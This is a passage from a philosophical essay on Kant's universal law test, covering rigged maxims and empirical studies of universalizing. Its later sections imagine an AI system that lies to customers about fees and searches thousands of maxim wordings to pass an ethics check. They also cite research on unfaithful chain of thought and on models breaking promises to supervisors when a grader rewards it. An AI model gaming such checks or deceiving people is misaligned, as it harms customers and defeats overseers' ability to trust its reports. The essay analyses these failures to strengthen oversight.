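Timmons observes that Kant's two formulas seem to involve different points of view. The universal law formula concerns the agent's own maxim and what she can consistently will. The Formula of Humanity, as Kant uses it in his catalogue of duties, concerns the kind of act, which a bystander can judge as well as the agent. Kant's text does not restrict the universal law test to the agent's or the bystander's point of view. In the *Groundwork*, he calls it "the general canon for all moral judgment of action", which would include judgments of other people. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes it as a test in which you conceive *yourself* as giving universal law through your maxim.

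Suppose the test is only for a person deciding what to do. The lie to Flitcraft is then a weak counterexample, because a man who honestly wants to know whether he may lie has no reason to word his maxim so that it passes. The train collector is still a problem, since his maxim can fail even when he asks in good faith. So is the avenger, whose maxim, on Korsgaard's reading, can pass even when he asks in good faith. The tennis player can honestly add that she would come at another time if the courts were full, but the fisher who skips the cleaning can just as honestly add that he would help if the others needed him. The hostess no longer refutes the test, because on this view it is only supposed to ensure that she decides as well as she can with the maxim she has.

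If the test is for an observer, the lie to Flitcraft is a more serious problem. The observer has to attribute a maxim to the liar and may have no idea what the liar would do on Wednesday. The observer could instead choose the description himself, which would let him condemn both the liar and the hostess, but he would need a theory of relevance to choose it. The collector and the avenger are as much trouble for the observer as for someone deciding what to do.

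One reason to think the test is for the deciding agent is that an observer who applies it to the lying borrower does not show that the borrower is inconsistent. As Korsgaard points out, the contradiction is in the universalized maxim, not in the maxim itself. Kleingeld places the contradiction in moral reflection, but an observer could do that reflecting on the borrower's behalf.

Milkman gives a reason to want the observer's judgment as well. He separates judgments about acts, which are right or wrong, from judgments about people and their motives, which are good or bad. This lets us say that someone did wrong from a good motive and perhaps deserves a lighter punishment. Most of us would want to say something like this about the hostess, that she treated her cook badly but her upbringing partly excuses her. If the test assesses only how well she decided, it cannot support the judgment that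 she treated her cook badly.

O'Neill (2018) would probably reply that these are different tasks, since she holds that knowledge is meant to fit the world and action to change it. On this view, the hostess planning her dinner is trying to change something, while a neighbour who criticises the dinner the next day is trying to describe it correctly. But the cook, who has to decide at nine o'clock on Christmas Eve whether to complain, can hardly avoid judging whether the hostess is treating her wrongly. People often need to judge someone else's act to decide how to act themselves. If so, a Kantian who applies the universal law test only to an agent's own decisions needs another principle for the cook to judge the hostess by, and the Formula of Humanity is the obvious candidate. To avoid this, O'Neill would have to show that the cook can decide well without judging the hostess.

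### Maxims that nobody holds

Several of the counterexamples depend on maxims that hardly anyone holds, such as stealing only from readers on the last page of Spinoza or rolling six dice to decide whether to commit a murder. Kantians often reply that a maxim nobody holds is no evidence against the test.

That reply is weak if the formula is supposed to be a criterion, so that an act is wrong *because* its maxim fails. The formula would then have to condemn every wrong act that a person could commit, including the murder that depends on the dice. A decision procedure only has to be reliable for the people who use it. Milkman says that deontic theory lacks a decision procedure if there is even one correctly described act whose status it cannot determine, but he adds that a procedure for a limited class of acts would still be worth having. A Kantian could settle for such a procedure and claim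 that the test works for the maxims people actually hold.

The free rider would still count against the test, because people often reason as he does. The man who robs only his younger brother would too, if there are many like him. But how people word their principles, and whether they narrow them to suit themselves, is partly a psychological question.

### What people do with "What if everyone did that?"

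Levine and colleagues studied what they call threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but hurts everyone if many do. In their first experiment, participants read short stories about wrongdoing and marked which of four explanations of the wrong they found convincing. For threshold problems, participants accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it in 77% of responses, and the explanation that the act had harmed someone in 20%. For acts such as hitting a person, they accepted the harm explanation in 90% of responses. They also accepted the "if everyone did it" explanation for these acts in 52%, though the researchers think it makes little sense there.

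In their main experiment, about 600 participants considered a holiday town where twenty people fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. The fish are safe if fewer than three people use it and will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows from asking the others that none of them will. In one version, the others are happy with the fish they have. In a second version, all nineteen would like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the fish. When nobody else was interested, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% when everyone was.

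John does the same thing in both versions and harms nobody. The others also behave the same way, and only their wishes differ. John could truthfully add "so long as the others hold back" to his maxim, as the free-riding fisher did, but more than half of the participants who read the second version still objected to what he did. This result is close to Wieland's proposal about other people's preferences and fits Pogge's suggestion that we imagine everyone feeling free to act. Levine and colleagues think people do imagine this, because otherwise people would have to conclude that it is wrong to become a dentist.

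To check whether the participants were only copying the other fishers' disapproval of the hook, the researchers told 250 people that all those fishers would like to use it but were committed to traditional fishing. If the fish would die out when too many people used the hook, 51% found it acceptable for John to use it, compared with 93% if the fish were safe however many people used it.

The researchers also put their account into a formula:

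P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β])

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did, and U(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. The lower U(n) is compared with U(0), the less likely a person is to find John's act acceptable. The number τ measures how strongly that comparison affects the judgment, and β measures any general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The formula compares outcomes, as a rule utilitarian might, and contains no contradictions, so Parfit's objections to contradictions do not apply to it.

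Another of their experiments bears on Korsgaard's reading. This time John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits. If too many people use the oil, the fish will die, which would harm the fishermen but not John. He could therefore still achieve his purpose if everyone used it, and 90% of a separate group agreed that he would be no less likely to do so. So his maxim passes on the practical reading. Yet 71% of participants found his act acceptable when the fishermen did not want the oil, and only 42% when they did. Korsgaard can reply that she is explaining what a rational person could will, whatever most people think, but then she cannot cite ordinary judgment in support of the practical reading in cases like this.

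Not everyone universalizes. When Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about John repeatedly, changing how many others were interested, 55% always approved and 18% always disapproved. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply where the number of interested people crossed the threshold. The researchers had excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions about the story, so these proportions could differ in the wider population.

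They found a weaker version of the pattern in 191 children aged four to eleven, who heard about a child taking a stone from a path for his rock collection. The children were more likely to approve if no other child wanted a stone. Most of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each, but 26 approved only when nobody else was interested and 11 did the reverse. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that people reason this way only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy.

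Participants who read the lake stories learned from them what would happen if many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people work this out for themselves. They made 39 short animations in which eight figures queue for water and one leaves the queue to go straight to it. On some maps everyone could do that without trouble, but on others they would all collide in a narrow passage. Forty-nine people judged whether the queue-jumper acted acceptably, without being prompted to think about the others leaving too. A computer simulation of everyone leaving the queue helped predict their answers, even after the researchers allowed for the actual benefits and harms. It did so for 64% of the participants individually, and none of them condemned queue-jumping on every map.

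A second group of fifty people said how much better or worse off everyone would be if all felt free to leave the queue. Their answers correlated strongly with the simulation (0.84). But their answers also changed when the map stayed the same and only the result of one person's queue-jumping changed. What actually happened may therefore affect what people imagine would happen if everyone did it. *How do People Universalize?* continues this work by comparing simulations in which the people in the queue plan further ahead or think harder about one another's moves.

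Economists have found something similar in games played for money. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites work by van Leeuwen and Alger, who found that a model combining universalizing with concern for other people's payoffs explained behaviour better than either alone. A review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, treats universalizing as a way of working out what everyone could agree to. That would make universalizing closer to Parfit's final formula than to Kant's, but Levine and colleagues say their experiments cannot show whether people are looking for an agreement or just adding up benefits.

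These results partly support Kant's claim that ordinary people already use his principle to guide their moral judgments. Many people do ask something like his question, but usually alongside others. They seem to care more about how everyone would fare if everyone acted the same way than about whether the agent could still achieve their purpose.

The experiments do not show how people choose a description, because the researchers supplied it: everyone in the lake study judged "using the new hook". Levine and colleagues point out that if John uses the hook on July 17, people might universalize permission for everybody to use it, for everybody named John to use it, or for everybody to use it on July 17. They compare choosing among these to the general problem of inferring a rule from a single instance, and leave it unresolved.

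Researchers could test this by describing an act with a dozen true details and asking one group which rule the agent was following. A second group would answer the same question while imagining that they had done the act themselves and stood to gain from it. If both groups left out the name and the date, rigged maxims would be poor evidence against the test as a procedure for people to use. If people chose narrower rules for themselves than for strangers, the critics would have an everyday version of the lie to Flitcraft. Neither result would help someone who thinks the formula explains why acts are wrong, because the formula would still have to condemn the murderer with the dice.

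## An AI optimizer that chooses its own descriptions

Suppose an energy company uses an AI system to answer customers who want to cancel their contracts. The system scores well when customers stay, and it could keep more of them by falsely saying that leaving costs £200. The company requires the system to state a maxim before it acts, and to drop any act whose maxim fails the universal law test. But the company lets the system word the maxim.

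The maxim "When a customer asks to cancel, I will invent a fee, to keep the contract" fails Kant's test because customers would stop believing what they heard about fees if every company did this. An employee might try two or three other wordings before she gave up or felt ashamed, but an AI optimizer can try thousands in a minute and keep one that passes.

### How search defeats the test

The system can make its maxim so narrow that it covers almost nobody. About half of all people were born on an even-numbered day of the month, so limiting the maxim to them halves the number of people it covers. A second, independent detail that is true of half of all people halves the number again. After thirty-three such details, the maxim covers one person in 2³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. The world has slightly fewer people than that, so on average about one person besides this customer will fit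 the description. With forty details, the chance that anyone else fits it is below 1%.

If every company lied about fees only to people who fit the description, hardly anyone would hear the lie, and customers would keep believing what they were told. The maxim passes for the same reason as the lie to Flitcraft. McCarty's reply that the victim would know about the law doesn't help, because the system can choose details that the customer cannot verify. For example, it can run her name and date of birth through a secret formula that produces a string of digits, and check whether each digit is even. She would know only that about one person in 8.6 billion hears a lie about fees.

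The formula also makes the details independent, because the digits of a well-scrambled string don't overlap the way ordinary details do. Tall people tend to have big feet, for example, so adding shoe size to a description that already gives height does not halve the number of matching people again.

Narrowing the maxim is only one method. The system can also describe the lie more vaguely, or name a different end, as the man at the pump could. Suppose that each wording it tries for a wicked act has a 1% chance of passing wrongly, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 wordings passes is

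1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. Sixty-nine tries are enough for an even chance. A more accurate test only makes the search longer. If one wording in 10,000 passed wrongly, 500 tries would succeed about 5% of the time, but 50,000 tries would bring the chance back to 99.3%.

The 1% is an invented figure, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Many of the 500 wordings might be paraphrases that pass or fail together. If they amounted to only twenty different attempts, the chance of a wrong pass would be about 18%. But a system that learned why each wording failed would be more likely to get a wrong pass than one that tried wordings at random. The calculation also assumes that the company ignores failed attempts. The company could allow only one attempt, but a system that knew how the test worked could run it privately and submit only a wording that passed.

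Searching through many wordings also makes a pass less informative. Suppose that harmless acts pass on the first wording 90% of the time and wicked ones 1% of the time. With only one wording per act, a harmless act is ninety times as likely to pass as a wicked one. But if the optimizer can try 500 wordings for each act, nearly every act passes, and the company learns almost nothing from the result.

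### "Find a wording that lets me do this"

A Kantian who follows O'Neill's 1975 account can reply that none of the 500 wordings is the system's actual maxim. If the customer had been born on an odd-numbered day, the system would have written "odd" instead of "even" and told the same lie. On this reply, the maxim to examine is the principle that stays the same in both cases, "When the test blocks something I am set to do, I will find a wording that passes, so that I can do it."

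This maxim seems to fail the test. If every system searched for a wording that passes, companies would know that a pass meant nothing and would stop letting systems act on that basis. The energy company's system could then no longer get permission this way, so universalizing the maxim defeats its purpose, just as it does for the lying borrower's maxim. Adding details about the customer doesn't change this, because the maxim never mentions her. The reply therefore addresses the feature that made the search work.

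However, looking for another wording is often right. When the tennis player's maxim failed, McCarty and Cholbi looked for a better description of what she was doing, and a system that books tennis courts might reasonably do the same. Condemning only searches for inaccurate wordings wouldn't be enough, because all thirty-three details about the customer are true. We would also have to condemn searches for wordings that leave out what matters, and we can't recognise those without knowing what matters.

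The system could also reword the higher-order maxim. For example, it could write "When a test may have misjudged an act, I will consider other descriptions, to avoid a mistake," which describes the same search and seems to pass the universal law test. To prevent this, someone else would have to write the higher-order maxim. But anyone who could do that reliably could have written the maxim about the fee in the first place.

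The search may also happen during training, before the system talks to a customer. If the developers rewarded the system both for keeping contracts and for passing the test, training would favour whatever ways of describing maxims led to passes. The finished system might then produce a suitable wording without searching for one. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that small models increasingly twisted the principles in their instructions to justify behaviour that training had rewarded. This makes the worry about training more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because those models were not taking Kant's test or comparing hundreds of wordings.

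Finally, the higher-order maxim describes the system's policy, but the company has to decide whether to allow a particular message. The system might have used the same search to get permission to mention a genuine discount. This is Parfit's problem about the Egoist who pays his debt. The company could block every message that came out of such a search, including the harmless ones. That would be a harsh way to treat a person, but a company might accept it in order to use the software safely.

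### Who writes the maxim in existing programs

In the software built so far to apply the universal law test, people word the maxims themselves. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) implements Korsgaard's practical reading of the test in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. The user writes the maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal, and supplies a few facts about the world.

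To prove that lying is wrong, for example, the program needs a definition on which a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and the assumption that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. With the same assumption, it proves that jokes are permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh also devised eight checks of whether a program behaves as Kantian ethics should, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The program passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none.

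Singh discovered one formal restriction on how a maxim can be worded. If the circumstances contain the act or the goal, as in "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", adding Kant's formula makes the logic inconsistent, so the program excludes such maxims. But this restriction does not exclude "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which Singh admits would pass.

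Singh leaves the choice of relevant circumstances to future work, but shows why it matters with the example of a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Another program would have to turn that situation into a maxim that mentions the hospital, and Singh suggests that machine learning might do this. If the learning system also scored better whenever the drone dropped its bombs, it would have the same incentive as the energy company's system to leave circumstances out.

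Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a newer system called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Here the programmer writes the maxim, which has only an act and a purpose. Olson leaves out the circumstances because they let people tailor a maxim until it passes. The logic also replaces names with variables. In Olson's example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel, and the corresponding law is

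∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

Under this law, every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to some agent. Jan no longer appears in the law, and Flitcraft would disappear from it in the same way. Karli may act on her maxim only if no contradiction follows from her willing both the maxim and the law.

This is a real improvement on a program that lets John Doe through. But the substitution affects only names, not the terms for acts and purposes. A programmer who wanted Karli to pass could define her purpose as having the money for a week in Oslo with a left-handed aunt. The law would then apply only to the very few people with that purpose. Circumstances can also get back into the description of the act. Olson says that the logic permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient because the purpose is to save the patient's life. But the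 patient's willingness is a circumstance, and it is now part of the act's description.

Olson's proof would still rule out Karli's lying promise if she wanted to go to Oslo with her aunt, but the reason has little to do with universal laws. Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes a false one, so Karli's own lie is enough to stop Jan from believing her, even if nobody else lies. In reality, lenders keep trusting borrowers even though some of them lie. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. But once the logic allows for a few lies, a lying promise could pass the test if few people share its purpose.

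Olson also admits that the logic takes the description of the act as given. In another example, Karli murders Jan. "karli destroys a collection of cells" also truly describes this act, and her maxim might pass under that description. Olson thinks that finding the proper description probably still requires moral judgment, and mentions Herman's and O'Neill's solutions as worth exploring.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) requires a maxim to state the most general conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. A man who steals a watch from a shop display could not mention its green strap in his maxim if he thought he was justified in taking any unguarded watch. This rule would also exclude the thirty-three details about the customer, since the energy company's system does not treat them as reasons for lying. But to apply the rule, we need to know what the system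 does treat as a reason.

### Finding the principle that drives behaviour

Applied to an AI system, O'Neill's 1975 view requires finding the principle that drives the system's behaviour, whatever maxim the system states. Engineers have an advantage over anyone judging Kant's borrower because they can rerun the same system with one detail changed, as often as they like.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer by giving twelve models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a sign that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such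 hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

If a model chooses an answer because the user seems to favour it, and then justifies the answer with chemistry, it has stated a reason that did not determine its choice. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. These counts show that the models mention the hint more often in their reasoning than in their answers. They don't establish Young's inference that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress this in their answers. The percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Three methods that Young had applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

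*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that some models keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. If both findings carry over to maxims, a system that had to write out hundreds of wordings to find one that passed would probably leave a record of the search, while a system that had learned in training to produce a suitable wording immediately would not.

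*Position* (2026) describes a version of the check that showed Kant's borrower would still have lied on Wednesday. Researchers change the factor that a model's explanation identified as decisive and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The paper also proposes training models to pass this check. That should make their explanations more accurate, but a model can also pass by changing its behaviour to fit its explanation. A system that learned to lie only to customers with the right digits would pass, and would then sincerely hold a rigged maxim, like the borrower who vows to lie only on Tuesdays.

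*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The study avoids relying on the model's stated reasons, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Researchers could state in the prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

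They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task.

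The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, the late version's behavior again depended more on what it had learned about the grader.

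This shows that beliefs about the grader strongly affected whether the late version kept its word. The model may have been acting on a principle like "I will break my promises when the grader rewards it, to get a high score," though this is an inference. If so, the universal law test has a definite maxim to examine, and the maxim probably fails, because if every model did this, supervisors would stop relying on such promises and would lock the tool instead.

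Some independent evidence supports the method. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, although the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader than the same models did without that training.

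The researchers list several limits. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. The extra documents could change a model in ways nobody intended. If the method finds nothing, that may only mean the model didn't absorb the documents. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers included, so a model might give more weight to something they left out.

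The energy company could adapt the experiment by training a copy of its system to believe that it no longer gets credit for keeping customers, then checking whether it stops lying about fees. If it did, the company would have good evidence that the score, rather than the digits, was driving the lies. The company would not need to test thirty-three details one by one, but someone would still have to suspect the score first.

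Even a correct answer might not be enough. Suppose the company finds that its system's principle is "I will say whatever keeps the contract, to raise my score." Like the indifferent pumper's principle, this leaves out the person who gets hurt.

### Training what the system notices

Herman's view instead requires training the system to treat the customer's reliance on it, but not her birthday, as morally relevant. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models can pick out such features.

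*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people. On short moral stories from earlier research, the models did as well as non-experts or better, but those stories had already left out most irrelevant details. On new stories written for the study, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding those features.

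In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with eight newer models. They wrote 1,000 cases and asked each model to list the morally relevant features. They added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat conversations, and asked again. The models often listed more or fewer features than before, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. On a scale where 1 means two lists match in meaning, the average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

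That is good evidence that irrelevant details don't easily distract these models when someone asks them what matters, but such details may still affect what a model decides. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral choices. In one small model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of choosing the option that followed a moral rule by over 30% on average, even where that option was clearly right. The effects on GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models, were weaker or unclear in several of the tests.

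A model can change its verdict without making a mistake. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of the 22 models tested changed their judgments depending on how the consequences were framed, how emotionally forceful the case was or how close the people involved were. Closeness, at least, can matter morally, since most people think we owe more to a friend than to a stranger.

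Herman's hostess example shows the limits of measuring stability. A model that had learned to overlook the hostess's cook would do so with or without the irrelevant details, and would score well. Kilov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model can give stable answers without being morally sensitive, and warn that reasoning well about written cases does not guarantee acting well in practice. The energy company's system can gain from how it words its maxim, whereas the models in the study gained nothing by leaving a feature out. Like the skilled swindler, it might correctly list the customer's reliance when asked and exploit it anyway.

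The study also relied on people, rather than the models, to judge which details were irrelevant. Two experts read a sample of the altered cases and agreed almost completely that the added details made no moral difference. Relying on human judgment is reasonable when the details are old chat conversations.

### Supplying relevance from outside

Timmons's view makes this explicit by requiring that someone other than the system decide what a maxim must mention. The company could write a list of questions about each message: whether any part of it is false, whether the customer is relying on it, and what she will lose if she believes it. A separate program could check the answers against the company's records and write the maxim: "When a customer relies on me to tell her what leaving costs, I will tell her something false, to keep the contract." That maxim fails the test, and it leaves out her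 birthday and the digits because none of the questions cover them.

Hoesch and Sticker require a maxim to mention *only* relevant features, so it can leave some out, while Timmons requires it to mention *all* of them. If there were ten relevant features, the system could choose among 1,024 combinations under the first rule, counting the one that mentions none, but would have only one option under Timmons's. An honest person would hardly notice the difference, but a system searching for a maxim that passes the test would have another chance to find one with each extra combination.

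Even with the description fixed, the system can still search by varying what it does. It could write 500 misleading messages and see which ones pass. A message such as "Many customers are surprised by what leaving costs them" might be strictly true, and the questions might not catch it. If each harmful message had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would again be 99.3%. The company would have to limit how many messages the system could try, or have people review the ones it chose. Reviewing randomly chosen drafts would miss the problem, because the search selects the messages that the test wrongly passes.

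The company also gains from keeping customers, so it may not be the right party to write the questions. It might leave out what the customer will lose, much as the hostess left out the cook. A regulator or the customers could insist on including that loss, but they would need a reason that did not depend on the company's list, and for this Timmons would appeal to the Formula of Humanity.

A follower of Wood might prefer to give the system that formula instead of the universal law test. Lindner and Bentzen produced a formal version of the formula in 2018. Olson objects that they had to base its judgments on an informal, subjective notion of how actions affect people. That may be a fair criticism, but the universal law programs also rely on informal judgments, which their users make when they write the maxims.

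Once the company has its list of questions, it doesn't need the universal law test to forbid lies about fees, just as Timmons doesn't need it for the lying promise. The test is more useful in cases like picking flowers in a park. Suppose the system keeps each departing customer on hold for an extra minute so that some will give up. One minute hardly matters to anyone. But if every energy company uses a copy of the same system, all the copies may do the same thing, and someone comparing ten suppliers would lose ten minutes. "What if everyone did that?" is then partly a question about what the software will actually do.
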